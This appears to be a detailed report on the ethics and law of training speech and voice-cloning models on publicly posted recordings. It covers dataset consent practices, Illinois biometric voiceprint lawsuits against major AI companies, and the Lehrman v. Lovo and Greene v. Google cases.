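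People in these discussions take licenses seriously. When vquilonr pointed out in *How this can be Apache-2.0 if it used Emilia as dataset* that a model trained on Emilia had a license allowing commercial use, the model's developers changed the license to a non-commercial one.

Ethics statements in recent papers vary widely. He et al. don't discuss the speakers' consent. They suggest research on detecting fake speech, so the risk they have in mind comes from what models produce. The Emilia2 team's statement addresses consent most fully. They write that they don't take public access alone as consent, and that they consider separately whether they may process a recording, train on it and republish it. However, they don't report how many recordings they rejected on these grounds, or describe asking any speaker for permission.

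*ParsVoice* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Faili and Shakery, 2025) treats the matter mainly as one of copyright. The researchers took 2,200 hours of Persian speech from audiobooks on the website IranSeda, relying on an Iranian rule that allows quotation for scientific and educational purposes. Each clip is short, but together they add up to about 1.3 hours per book, which is a large amount to count as quotation. Rights holders can ask to have audio left out of future releases. The researchers encourage anyone who deploys a cloned voice to get the speaker's consent. This leaves consent to whoever makes the clone, who may be unable to identify or reach the narrator.

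### The host's episodes as flows of information

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity can distinguish these uses, though a license can't. The table below compares each flow of information with ordinary listening and lists the changes in sender, recipient, type of information and transmission principle. The host is the subject of the information in every flow.

| Who gets the episode | What changes | Result |
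|---|---|---|
| A listener | Nothing | Fits the norms of podcasting |
| An archive | The recipient is an institution. The principle changes if it keeps episodes she has withdrawn. | Fits, if she can have episodes removed |
| A developer training speech recognition | The recipient is a developer. The principle becomes "for building a tool." | No settled norm, but a mild case, because the model outputs words |
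| A developer training a base model | Recipient and principle, as for speech recognition. The type now includes the sound of her voice. With Emilia, the dataset's maintainers are also a new sender. | No settled norm, so the result depends on who gains and who loses |
| Someone cloning her | The recipient is one person or company. The type is her voice, separate from anything she said. The principle becomes "for speaking as her." | A breach, unless she agreed |

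Some of these entries depend on the description chosen. For instance, a speech recognizer also processes the sound of her voice, but only the base model is trained to reproduce that sound.

The results differ when the subject is a celebrity. Studios, broadcasters and fans post most recordings of celebrities. People may record, store, quote and mock celebrities more freely than others, so archiving and research are easier to justify. Cloning is no easier to justify, because more listeners know a celebrity's voice, so a clone can be used to mislead or sell to more people.

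A private person may have posted a wedding speech publicly only because a link was the simplest way to share it with relatives. He wouldn't expect even an archive to collect it. Training a base model on the speech would probably do him little harm, but it is further from what he intended than training on a published show is from what its creator intended.

The person who posts a recording of a child is usually a parent, who can't fully speak for the adult the child will become. Emilia2's software labels some voices as children's, but only to describe how they sound, and none of the filters the team describes removes children. The team could easily use the label to exclude them, although it would sometimes be wrong. Speech recognition for children needs children's speech, but researchers can record it with the parents' permission.

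Bystanders include a caller to the show or a person talking at the next table. Emilia's software assigns a number to each voice it separates, so the dataset can include several clean clips of someone who spoke for a minute. The caller knew she was on a podcast and has little reason to object to listeners or an archive, but the person at the next table didn't know about the recording. Neither posted it or chose its license. Dropping speakers with little airtime would protect most bystanders with little loss of data, and the software already measures how long each person talks.

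### The case for training freely

A developer might want to train a base model on the host's episodes without asking her. The most intuitive argument for letting him is a comparison with human mimics. Impressionists and actors study other people's speech, and children learn to talk from it, and none of them need permission. They acquire a general skill and do wrong only if they use it to pass themselves off as someone else.

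Her contribution would also be tiny. He and colleagues trained two kinds of model on 5,000 to 134,000 hours of speech. With more data, the similarity between one model's clones and the real speakers rose from 0.587 to 0.636 on conversational speech. If every hour had contributed equally, 200 hours would have raised the score by less than 0.0001. The real figure is probably lower, because most of the improvement came in the first 46,000 hours and scores leveled off at around 100,000.

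The harm she fears comes from a clone that endorses a product or asks her mother for money. On this view, the law should regulate only outputs. A base model can't do either of these things until somebody gives it a sample of her voice, and keeping her out of the training data wouldn't prevent that. A ban on deceptive clones would protect her, and it would be easier to enforce than a limit on training data, because victims can hear a published clone, while training data is often secret.

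Finally, speakers of some languages need the data much more than others. Before ParsVoice, the largest open Persian dataset for speech generation had 86 hours from a single speaker. When a multilingual model was adapted to Persian with 120 hours of ParsVoice, a speech recognition system got 43% of the words in its output wrong. With the full 2,200 hours, the error rate was 18%. In the Emilia2 team's tests across 24 languages, its two models had average word error rates of 8% and 10%, compared with 40% or more for three other open systems, though those systems probably had little training in many of the languages.

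Disabled people can benefit too. Someone losing her speech to motor neurone disease can keep a synthetic version of her voice, but only because developers first trained a base model on recordings of many other people. Blind people use synthetic speech to read screens, and deaf people use automatic captions, which depend on speech recognition trained on data like Granary's.

### Objections and replies

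The comparison with mimics doesn't account for scale. A mimic spends years on a few dozen voices and can't hand the skill to anyone else, while strangers can download a base model that can copy almost any voice. This is a reason to restrict voice-cloning models in general, but a weak reason to leave out the host's episodes in particular, because they add almost nothing to the danger.

Her tiny contribution also weakens the developer's position. If leaving her out doesn't make the model worse, he has no good reason to refuse when she asks. Even if many people refused, the loss would be slight for models the size of those He and colleagues trained. In the Twitter survey, 29% said they would opt out of all academic research. If the extended Emilia lost the same share of its English speech, 139,000 hours would shrink to about 99,000, which is roughly where He and colleagues saw the gains level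 off. Larger models may need more data.

Refusals would matter more for languages with less data. The same rate of refusal would cut Korean from 7,500 hours to about 5,300, a range where more data still helps a great deal. A Korean podcaster with 200 hours of episodes could have supplied about a third of the Korean speech in the first Emilia. The arguments that no single voice matters much and that small languages need the data are each reasonable, but they are hard to use together because individual voices matter most where data is scarce.

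Scarcity may also make it more practical to ask speakers for permission. ParsVoice has about 1,800 speakers, as counted by software, and many are professional narrators named on the audiobooks. Developers might not need all of them. A model trained on 530 hours already had a word error rate of 20%. When Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data for about the same number of steps, the gaps between the models narrowed, and no amount of data was best on every measure. A few hundred hours from narrators who agreed might provide most of the benefit.

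Regulating only outputs would not cover what happens to the dataset. Emilia's labeled clips are available to anyone who accepts its terms, and heeheechoi went from training data to a single person's voice in one post. A rule on published clones would apply only after someone had picked a speaker and used her voice. Developers could reduce this problem by releasing models without the audio, or by releasing links instead of clips, as the Emilia2 team plans to do.

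Some uses of cloned voices deceive nobody but would still trouble the people in the recordings. In *HEAR Who Said What*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) wanted to teach a model to tell speakers apart by voice rather than by guessing from the words. They took about 5,200 clips of real conversations from an existing research dataset and used voice cloning to put some of the lines in other speakers' voices, producing about 20,000 clips. The purpose is harmless and useful, but real people now seem to say things that others said. Whether this wrongs them depends on whether one thinks people have a claim over their voices even when they suffer no harm.

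Even with a ban on clones, the host could lose advertising work, or a Persian narrator could lose the next book, to a synthetic voice that resembles nobody. Letting them veto training on their recordings wouldn't help much either, since developers could train a similar voice on other people. They have a better claim to a share of the proceeds, but speakers would have to pursue it together because each one contributes so little.

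Contextual integrity's presumption in favor of existing customs is a problem here too, since it would have counted against search engines and automatic captions when they were new. It's also unclear whose customs count. Engineers have collected speech from YouTube since at least 2017 and could say that this is now the norm. But the speakers had no part in forming that norm, and most of them have probably never heard of these datasets, so it's hard to treat the practice as a norm that binds them too.

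The theory still allows a new practice that serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. Captions and translations pass this test easily, because they bring the host listeners she couldn't otherwise reach. Base models can dub her show into Korean, but they also produce the synthetic speech that the Emilia2 team had to filter out of its sources, and they give listeners reason to doubt genuine episodes. These models would serve the setting better if developers left out recordings of children and bystanders, honored removal requests before each training run, and stopped sharing labeled clips of people who never agreed to be cloned.

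## The Illinois voiceprint lawsuits over training on public recordings

Most people whose voices are in datasets like Emilia never find out, and few American laws would let them sue if they did. One exception is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which allows people to sue a company that collects their voiceprint without written permission. In May 2026, seven people sued nine companies that make voice AI under the act.

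Meisel (2026), in *Tech giants sued over 'stealing' voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*, lists the defendants as Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Samsung. The plaintiffs, all Illinois residents, are retired Chicago television journalists Carol Marin and Phil Rogers; podcasters Robin Amer, Yohance Lacour and Alison Flowers; and audiobook narrators Lindsey Dorcus and Victoria Nassif. They filed nine proposed class actions in Chicago's federal court within three days, though Flowers is not a plaintiff against Amazon or Apple. They allege that each company trained its models on recordings publicly available online and took their voiceprints in the process.

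All of this is still allegation. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling in any of the nine suits.

### What the statute requires

Illinois passed the Act in 2008. It protects "biometric identifiers," a category that covers voiceprints, fingerprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. A company that handles them has five duties under Section 15:

- (a) publish a policy on how long it keeps the data and when it destroys them
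- (b) tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release, all before collecting anything
- (c) not sell the data or otherwise profit from them
- (d) not disclose them without consent, with some exceptions
- (e) protect them with reasonable care

None of these duties has an exception for voices taken from public recordings. A company that makes a voiceprint of the podcast host needs her written release, whether the recording came from a private phone call or her public feed. The fact that a recording was public is therefore not a defence by itself, and the company has to argue that it never made a voiceprint.

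Musicians had already brought similar claims under the Act against Google and the music generators Suno and Uncharted Labs. In ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*, Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, called such claims novel and said they might let plaintiffs get around fair use, the copyright defence AI developers usually rely on.

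### What a class of 10,000 could recover

A winning plaintiff can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual losses if those are larger. The total depends heavily on what counts as one violation.

In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in a case about fingerprint scans at the restaurant chain White Castle that a new claim arises with every scan. White Castle estimated that claims from about 9,500 workers could cost it $17 billion. The legislature amended the Act in August 2024 so that a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits a single violation, and the person can recover at most once for it. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the amendment retroactively in *Clay v. Union Pacific*. According to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026), experts expect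 settlements to shrink as a result. Illinois state courts don't have to follow *Clay*, but the nine suits are in federal court.

| What counts as a violation, for 10,000 people | At $1,000 | At $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One per person | $10 million | $50 million |
| One per person for each of the five duties | $50 million | $250 million |
| One for every training clip | $720 billion | $3.6 trillion |

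The plaintiffs argue for the middle row, citing *Clay*. The last row shows the total that the old way of counting could have produced if every class member had 200 hours online, like the host, and a court had treated each ten-second clip as a separate collection. Few companies could have risked a trial with that much at stake.

The $250 million in the middle row is much less daunting. NVIDIA had revenue of about $216 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, so it takes in that much in roughly ten hours. Actual settlements are often smaller still. In the first voiceprint settlement, in 2023, Whole Foods paid $300,000 for 330 warehouse employees, or about $900 each before any legal fees.

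The plaintiffs have also asked for court orders that could matter more than the money. They want NVIDIA to name the sources of its voice data, destroy the voiceprints, and either destroy its models or retrain them without the unlawfully obtained data.

### Did the companies use these recordings?

The NVIDIA suit shows how hard this is to establish from outside. According to the *Complaint* (2026) from the plaintiffs' law firm, Loevy + Loevy, NVIDIA has named some of its smaller datasets but has never identified the roughly 70,000 hours of audio behind Magpie TTS Flow, a voice-cloning model, or the more than 50,000 hours behind Fugatto, an audio model. The plaintiffs therefore plead "on information and belief," which means they have reason to believe the facts they allege but can't yet prove them.

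Phil Rogers, for example, has thousands of hours of clean, solo speech in a Chicago station's online archive, and a long interview about his career is on YouTube. The plaintiffs argue that NVIDIA prefers this kind of audio, that it built Granary largely from YouTube collections, and that it has refused to disclose the rest. They also cite a 2024 report by the news site 404 Media that NVIDIA was processing about a human lifetime of video every day.

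This makes it plausible that NVIDIA used Rogers's voice, but it is well short of proof. YODAS, the largest of Granary's YouTube sources, contains only videos with a Creative Commons license, so many YouTube videos aren't in it. Granary is also weak evidence of what the cloning models were trained on, because the plaintiffs themselves say NVIDIA used it to train Canary and Parakeet, which are speech recognition models.

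Google and Meta challenged this point when they asked judges to dismiss their cases in late July. According to Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026), Google said it trains on licensed YouTube content and that the plaintiffs allege no facts showing it used their voices. Meta likewise argued that nothing supports the claim that it took in their recordings.

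At this stage the plaintiffs need only allege enough to support a reasonable inference, and judges will have to decide how much to expect from people who can't see the training data. A strict standard would favor developers that keep their data secret. NVIDIA published Granary, and the plaintiffs are using it as evidence against the company, but they would have had less to work with if NVIDIA had disclosed nothing.

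### Does training extract a voiceprint?

Suppose a company did train on the host's episodes. The Act doesn't define "voiceprint," so the lawyers are fighting over the word.

The plaintiffs suing NVIDIA argue that a speech model learns to reproduce what makes voices distinctive, including pitch, timbre, accent and rhythm, and stores this as numerical parameters that it uses to generate speech. NVIDIA's documentation for Magpie TTS Flow describes the model as capturing a speaker's "unique voice audio signature" from a five-second sample. The plaintiffs say that data good enough to reproduce someone's voice are a voiceprint in any ordinary sense, whatever engineers call them. They also allege that the same extraction happens during base-model training, because the model acquires the ability then.

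The last step is the weak one. The documentation describes what happens when a user supplies a sample to clone. Nobody disputes that the model must then represent that voice, but it doesn't follow that training left behind a separate representation of every speaker in the training data.

Google (2026) made this objection in a June brief asking a judge to dismiss one of the musicians' suits. Its lawyers relied on *Black's Law Dictionary* and an opinion of the Illinois attorney general to argue that a voiceprint must isolate the features that distinguish one person's voice and be usable to identify that person. They said the musicians themselves had described the opposite, training that anonymized the recordings, chopped them up and mixed them together. They added that a model's ability to sing as a baritone or a soprano shows only that it learned what baritones and sopranos sound like.

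The lawyers also cited an earlier ruling by the same judge, Sunil Harjani. In *Martell v. X Corp.* (2024), a man claimed that software must be scanning the faces in uploaded photos because it computes a unique code for each photo. Harjani dismissed the claim because such a code need not describe the face.

Google's lawyers noted that the musicians hadn't found a single voiceprint or recognizable singer in the 800 million parameters of Magenta RealTime, a relative of Google's music generator. This is Google's strongest point, since it has released the parameters and anyone can search them. The absence of a find is suggestive, but it is hard to search 800 million numbers for something nobody has defined.

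The brief also has a footnote about the privacy notice for ProducerAI, a Google music product. The notice says the product's models "may extract a biometric voiceprint" from vocals that users upload. Google's lawyers replied that the notice applies only to those uploads and has nothing to do with the plaintiffs. That is correct, but the notice means Google accepts that an AI model can extract a voiceprint from a recording. The parties still dispute whether training does so.

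Part of the answer probably lies in the steps around training, which both sides discuss less than the model itself. A developer who separates speakers by their embeddings, as Emilia's software does, has measured the host's voice to tell it apart from her guests' voices, and the resulting list of numbers can be matched against any other recording of her. That list fits Google's own definition very closely, except that it comes without a name. Deleting it a minute later wouldn't cure a violation, because the duty to get a release applies to collection.

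NVIDIA has also said that it refined Magpie with a reward system that used speaker verification models, which judge whether two clips come from the same person. The plaintiffs cite this statement. It is better evidence than the marketing language about audio signatures, but it doesn't establish whose voices were used at that stage.

### Do the finished weights contain one?

The plaintiffs also allege that NVIDIA still has their voiceprints inside its models. In their words, "the biometric data and the product are the same thing." If a court agreed, publishing a model's weights would mean publishing the voiceprints of everyone in its training data, and NVIDIA couldn't recall the copies. The claims about retention, profit and disclosure depend heavily on this theory.

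A convincing clone of Marin's voice wouldn't prove that a model was trained on her recordings, because a model can clone a voice from a short sample even if that speaker was never in its training data.

Better evidence would come from testing models that can generate a voice without a reference clip. An expert could generate thousands of clips this way, compute their speaker embeddings, and check whether these are closer to the embeddings of people in the training data than to those of similar people outside it.

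There is less research on memorization in speech models than in image models. The best-known image study is *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. They took the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and had the model generate 500 pictures from each image's caption. The model reproduced about a hundred of the originals as near copies, including a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz. That is a tiny fraction, but it shows that a generator's weights can hold a recognizable picture of a named person. Duplication made memorization more likely, which suggests that the host's trailer, copied across many sites, is at greater risk than her back catalogue.

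Tseng, Kao and Lee (2021, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Self-supervised Speech Models*) tested models that convert audio into general-purpose representations. Using only the models' outputs, they could often tell whether a given speaker had been in the training data. The models therefore process those speakers' audio differently, but this falls short of containing a voiceprint, since an attacker needs recordings of the speaker to begin with and the models don't generate speech. A test of this kind could still help plaintiffs with the earlier step of showing that a company used their recordings.

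Models vary enormously in how much they could memorize. Fugatto has 2.5 billion parameters and was trained on at least 50,000 hours of audio, which works out to up to 50,000 parameters per hour, or 100 kilobytes at two bytes each. That is around 900 times as much per hour as ZONOS3-Mini has, and ample room to describe every speaker in its training data. Fugatto may not have stored such descriptions, but the argument that a model is too small to remember anyone can't settle all nine cases.

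### What judges have decided so far

No court has ruled on whether training on public recordings collects voiceprints. The nearest decisions concern companies that processed speech from their own customers.

Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, a legal analysis by a compliance company, reviews the two most relevant cases. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a customer sued over an AI system that took drive-through orders. The judge reasoned that pitch, accent or volume alone can't identify anyone. But the judge let the case continue because the customer had also alleged that the system took mechanical measurements of voices and used them to recognize returning customers.

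In *Delgado v. Meta*, the plaintiff sued over speech that users sent through Facebook and Messenger. The US District Court for the Northern District of California let the voiceprint claims go ahead in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), noting that Meta's patents described ways to make voiceprints and identify users with them, and that its privacy notice mentioned recordings that could identify people. In 2026 the court refused to end the case before trial. The judge held that a plaintiff need only show that Meta's data could identify her, not that Meta had identified her, and the evidence on whether the data could do so was disputed. The judge expressly left open what distinguishes a voiceprint from a recording.

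*Delgado* helps the narrators and journalists with speaker embeddings, which can plainly be used to identify someone, but it helps them less with model weights. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California held that a "face signature," a string of numbers made from a photo, fell outside the Act because it couldn't identify the person. Google's lawyers rely on *Zellmer*. Neither decision binds the judges in Chicago.

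Two other rulings on voice data had different outcomes. In November 2025, a Chicago judge let Alexa users sue Amazon as a class of Illinois residents for whom the company had created a voiceprint since June 2014, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alexa Users Win Class Status in Amazon Biometric Privacy Suit* (2025). That case concerned voiceprints made to recognize users. In September 2026, Meta won a voiceprint case under California law because the plaintiff had authorized the use of his voice data, according to Kimery's *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (2026).

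Google hopes for something similar from YouTube's terms of service. Its lawyers argue that the musicians licensed Google to use whatever they uploaded. That argument may work against people who uploaded their own recordings, but a broadcasters' association produced Rogers's career interview, and publishers usually distribute audiobooks. NVIDIA doesn't run a video site, so it has no such agreement to cite.

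The cases closest to training on public files are about faces. IBM collected photographs from Flickr for a dataset called Diversity in Faces. In 2020 a judge let most of a suit against IBM continue, rejecting IBM's argument that the Act's exclusion of photographs also protects measurements taken from them (Biometric Update, *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*). The same reasoning would distinguish a podcast from a voiceprint computed from it. Google, which is accused of using the same dataset, failed to end a similar case in December 2024, though the judge had narrowed it (Konnath, 2024, *Google Must Face Trimmed BIPA Suit Over IBM Dataset*).

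Amazon and Microsoft had more success. They had also obtained IBM's dataset, and they argued that an Illinois statute doesn't apply to training conducted elsewhere. In October 2022 a federal judge in Seattle agreed and ruled for both. That ruling may be the most serious obstacle to the nine suits. The plaintiffs say that NVIDIA trained its models in the United States, but they don't claim that any of the training took place in Illinois. They argue that the statute still applies because the voices originated in Illinois, the names and descriptions attached to the recordings pointed there, and NVIDIA sells its products there. The first two arguments are stronger than they would be for people whose photos were included in a Flickr dataset, because a retired Chicago newsman's recordings are obviously from Chicago. An ordinary podcaster who never mentions where she lives would have a harder time.

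Other cases are still pending. Musicians including Jason Isbell added Illinois voiceprint claims to a suit against Suno in Boston. The judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss on November 25, 2026, without ruling on those claims. Houghton's *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (2026) explains that the judge denied the motion only because the musicians had filed a new complaint the day before. Meta wants an Illinois judge to dismiss claims that it trained on Facebook and Instagram users' faces. According to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, Meta argues that the plaintiffs can't show it used their photos and that owning a financial services subsidiary exempts it from the Act.

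### Asking customers for consent, but not speakers

The plaintiffs emphasize that companies treat the voices their customers clone differently from the voices they train on. NVIDIA's terms require customers who build a synthetic voice to hold sufficient rights to the recordings they use, and at launch in 2025 it advised cloning only "target speakers who have consented to such use." It withheld Fugatto from release, partly over fears of impersonation. It limited PersonaPlex, a conversational model, to 18 preset voices, and it worked with a fraud-detection company on detecting fakes. The plaintiffs allege that it built no comparable safeguards for people whose voices it trained on. Google requires written consent from people who upload their voices to its Custom Voice product, according to Loevy + Loevy's *Illinois Journalists, Actors, and Vocal Artists File Class-Action Lawsuits*.

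This criticism is fair, but it proves less than the plaintiffs want. A company can consistently believe that cloning a person requires her consent and that training on thousands of people doesn't, just as one can distinguish forging a signature from teaching handwriting. The contrast would matter most for damages. If training does turn out to collect voiceprints, a company that had thought carefully about consent will find it harder to call its failure merely negligent, and damages per violation could rise from $1,000 to $5,000.

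The plaintiffs are also a little inconsistent about consent. They contrast the undisclosed data with NVIDIA's public-domain and licensed datasets, as though those raised no problem. One of these datasets comes from LibriVox, whose volunteers read old books aloud and give up their copyright in the recordings. Giving up copyright is not the same as signing a release for a voiceprint, so under the plaintiffs' own theory, NVIDIA also needed a release from every Illinois volunteer.

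Taken literally, that theory would make it close to impossible to train on speech from the open web. A developer would have to work out which of the millions of speakers the plaintiffs describe are in Illinois, find them and get their signatures. The plaintiffs say that NVIDIA "chose speed and scale over compliance." They may be right, but a rule that only collections of recruited speakers could satisfy would also stop a university group from building speech recognition from web audio, if the Act covers the group and its software computes a speaker embedding at any stage.

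### Competing with the narrators

The harm Dorcus and Nassif allege mostly concerns their work. Human narrators charge about $250 to $400 for each finished hour of an audiobook, so a ten-hour novel costs between $2,500 and $4,000. The plaintiffs say NVIDIA's models can narrate one for a fraction of that. NVIDIA markets Magpie TTS Flow as "ideal for studio dubbing and podcast narration." The plaintiffs also say major publishers have begun using AI narration. Nassif, a Lebanese-Palestinian American who narrates books in Arabic-accented English, fears losing this specialty to models that can produce accents on request.

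The plaintiffs argue that the machines can do narrators' work because they were trained on recordings of the people they replace. That is true of narrators as a group, and it gives the complaint about competition a moral force that it wouldn't have against a cheaper human narrator. The claim is doubtful for any single narrator, since NVIDIA could have done without the more than 200 audiobooks Dorcus narrated.

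The Act is poorly suited to this grievance. It sets a fixed sum for the taking of a voiceprint, so Dorcus would receive the same $1,000 as someone whose only recording is a two-minute wedding toast. At her trade's rates, $1,000 pays for two and a half to four hours of finished audio. The plaintiffs have added claims for actual damages, for NVIDIA's profits and under Illinois's right of publicity law, which fit lost income better but are harder to prove.

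Voice actors worry about much more than lost bookings. For *PRAC3* (2025), Sharma, Zhou and Berisha interviewed 20 professional voice actors, starting from an existing ethical framework for creative workers built on consent, credit and compensation. The actors described risks that the framework misses, such as clones of their voices appearing in erotic content, offensive political messages or memes. They also feared being blamed for what a clone did, for example in a financial scam. Very few had support from a lawyer or a union. The researchers therefore added privacy, reputation and accountability to the framework, and named the study after the six principles.

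Twenty interviews can show what kinds of harm worry people in the trade, but not how common those harms are. Most of the harms the actors described come from clones, and winning a case against NVIDIA over training wouldn't stop people from making them. It might get the actors paid, though, and a class action is one of the few ways into court for people who seldom have a lawyer.

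## Two American lawsuits over imitated voices: Lehrman v. Lovo and Greene v. Google

Other Americans have sued over the clones themselves. In New York, two voice actors are suing Lovo for selling copies of their voices. In California, a former radio host is suing Google because he believes one of its products speaks in his voice. Judges have let parts of both cases go ahead, but neither has reached trial.

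### How Lovo got the actors' voices

Lovo sells subscriptions to Genny, a program that reads text aloud in a choice of voices. In 2019 and 2020, people working for Lovo hired Linnea Sage and Paul Lehrman on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, without naming the company. Sage's client told her he wanted test scripts for radio ads, which only his team would use. Lehrman asked for a guarantee before delivering his recordings, and his client promised to use them only for internal academic research. Sage earned $400 and Lehrman $1,200.

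In July 2023 the two listened to an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* and heard a synthetic narrator that sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo was selling this voice under the name Kyle Snow, and a copy of Sage's as Sally Coleman. When the actors' lawyer complained, Lovo replied that it had made both characters from the Fiverr recordings and had permission to do so, which meant the actors did not have to prove whose voices they were.

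Lehrman and Sage had sold these recordings privately, on conditions, and nobody had posted them. Anyone can download the podcast host's episodes without promising her anything, so she could use only some of Lehrman and Sage's arguments.

### Copyright in the clone, and in training

On July 10, 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken ruled in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* on whether the actors would have a case if everything they alleged were true.

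The actors argued that Genny infringed their copyright whenever it spoke in their voices. Oetken dismissed this claim for good. Copyright in a sound recording covers the sounds in that recording, and the US Copyright Act expressly allows other people to make a new recording that imitates them, however closely. He thought the actors were really asking for copyright in their voices, which the Act doesn't offer. The host would face the same problem, because a clone of her reading a new sentence copies none of her show, even if she owns all 200 hours of it. Oetken left open the unusual case of a clone that regenerates an existing recording exactly.

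Another of Sage's claims, for copyright infringement, survived easily. Lovo had played a clip of her real recording beside the clone in an investor presentation, then posted the presentation on YouTube. She therefore had a copyright claim over a few seconds of her own speech in an advertisement, but not over a product that could say anything in her voice.

Accounts of the training claim differ. The headline of MLex's *Lovo escapes copyright, trademark claims over AI-powered voice product* (2025) suggests that Lovo won on copyright altogether, while Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors Advance Some Claims in AI Clone, Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed "several" copyright claims. Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* is more exact, explaining that the actors could amend the training claim and try again.

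The opinion supports them. The actors had alleged only that Lovo used their voices to train Genny, without explaining, even in general terms, what training is. Oetken therefore couldn't tell which of a copyright owner's rights Lovo might have infringed. He dismissed the claim but suggested that fixing it might be "straightforward," since the actors could rely on general information about how AI models work. He did not rule that training is lawful. Lovo had raised fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying, in a single sentence, and Oetken neither accepted the defence nor ruled it out. He also found it plausible that the promises made on Fiverr excluded training a commercial model.

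After the actors filed a new complaint, Lovo (2025) moved again in September to dismiss the training claim, and the actors responded in October with *Lehrman et al v. Lovo Inc* (2025). Lovo's lawyers called the new complaint "conclusory, speculative" in their *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) and said it still didn't identify the rights at issue. No ruling on the motion seems to have been reported since. If Lovo wants to rely on fair use, it will probably have to wait. Thompson Coburn's *Courts Are Not Short Circuiting AI Copyright Claims at the Pleading Stage* describes a judge who refused to consider that defence so early in a suit over the training of BloombergGPT, a financial language model.

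### Trademark, contract and publicity

The actors also relied on federal trademark law, which prohibits misleading people about who made or endorsed a product. Oetken accepted that a voice can work like a trademark and rejected Lovo's argument that only celebrities are protected. But he reasoned that Lehrman and Sage sell their voices as the product itself, and compared them to Babe Ruth, whose daughters lost a suit over a baseball calendar because the photographs of him were part of its contents and didn't indicate who had made it.

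He also worried about a newcomer who happens to sound like Lehrman. Trademark law doesn't require an intent to imitate, so Lehrman could have sued this person for working with their natural voice. The host might have a stronger claim if somebody used a clone of her voice to advertise mattresses, because her listeners could believe that she had endorsed them. That would resemble the older cases about celebrities in advertisements.

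The contract claims survived. Oetken held that the Fiverr messages could amount to a binding written agreement even though Lovo's people had used screen names. The host has no such messages from anyone who downloads her show.

The claim of most use to her is under New York's version of the right of publicity, the right to control commercial use of one's name, likeness or voice. Sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law let a living person sue if someone uses her voice in New York, for advertising or trade, without her written consent. Oetken rejected Lovo's three main attempts to escape it:

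- New York amended its law in 2021 to cover digital replicas of dead people, and Lovo argued that this must leave out replicas of the living. He answered that the state's courts had already applied the law to computer-generated images of living people, and he saw no reason to treat voices differently.
- Lovo had sold the voices under invented names. He wrote that excusing this would open a huge loophole, because the law is about whether people can recognize the person.
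- The law allows one year to sue, counted from first publication. He thought the clock might restart because Genny keeps producing new clips in the actors' voices.

None of the requirements for the actors' publicity claim concerns how Lovo got the recordings. The actors would have the same claim if Lovo had taken their voices from a podcast, so a recording being public is no defence here. But the law covers only advertising and trade, and it makes exceptions for news and matters of public interest. A fan who used a clone of a podcast host's voice to read the weather aloud at home would not be breaking it.

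Lovo had promised subscribers "full commercial rights" to everything they generated, but Oetken found that a customer who used the Kyle Snow voice in an advertisement might also be liable to Lehrman. He therefore let the actors proceed under New York's consumer protection laws as well. He dismissed their remaining claims, including one for fraud. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc*, he found that New York's publicity law displaced the claims for unjust enrichment and conversion (the civil version of theft).

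### Greene v. Google and Midler v. Ford

David Greene hosted *Morning Edition*, a news program on the US public radio network NPR, for nearly a decade and now hosts podcasts. Google's NotebookLM turns documents into a podcast-like conversation between two synthetic hosts, one male and one female. Greene says colleagues and users told him the male host was him. He sued Google in a California state court in January 2026. Google says it based the voice on a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*.

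Greene argues in his complaint that "public accessibility does not equate to unrestricted commercial use." His best support is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.*, a case about a human imitator. In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency asked the singer Bette Midler to perform one of her songs in a car commercial. She refused, so the agency hired one of her former backup singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Ford had permission to use the song, and copyright law allows imitation. A federal appeals court nevertheless ruled for Midler in 1988, holding that a company breaks California law if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The public sale of Midler's records didn't weaken her claim, and it was part of the reason so many people knew her voice.

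In March 2026 Google moved Greene's case to federal court. It argued that his claims were really about copying his recordings, and federal copyright law overrides state claims that amount to copyright claims. If Google had been right, Greene could have sued only under copyright law and would have had very little to claim, because copyright law permits imitation and NPR presumably owns the recordings that made his voice famous.

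On July 23 Judge Charles Breyer sent the case back to state court. He reasoned in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) that all four of Greene's claims concern NotebookLM's output, a voice like Greene's, rather than what Google may have copied to build the product. Greene also alleged copying, but only as the means by which Google took his voice.

Google relied on *Laws v. Sony*, in which the singer Debra Laws sued over another artist's song that sampled her recording. She lost because her complaint was entirely about the use of that recording. Breyer distinguished Greene's case by saying that a performance can be fixed in a recording but a voice can't, since no recording contains all of it. Google also argued that *Midler* involved a human mimic. Breyer replied that the ruling was about imitating a voice, whether by a person or a machine.

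In a footnote to the order that is relevant to training, Breyer also wrote that copyright law would override any claim by Greene that copying his recordings was in itself an unfair business practice. On this reasoning, a speaker can use state law against an imitation, but a complaint about copying has to be a copyright claim.

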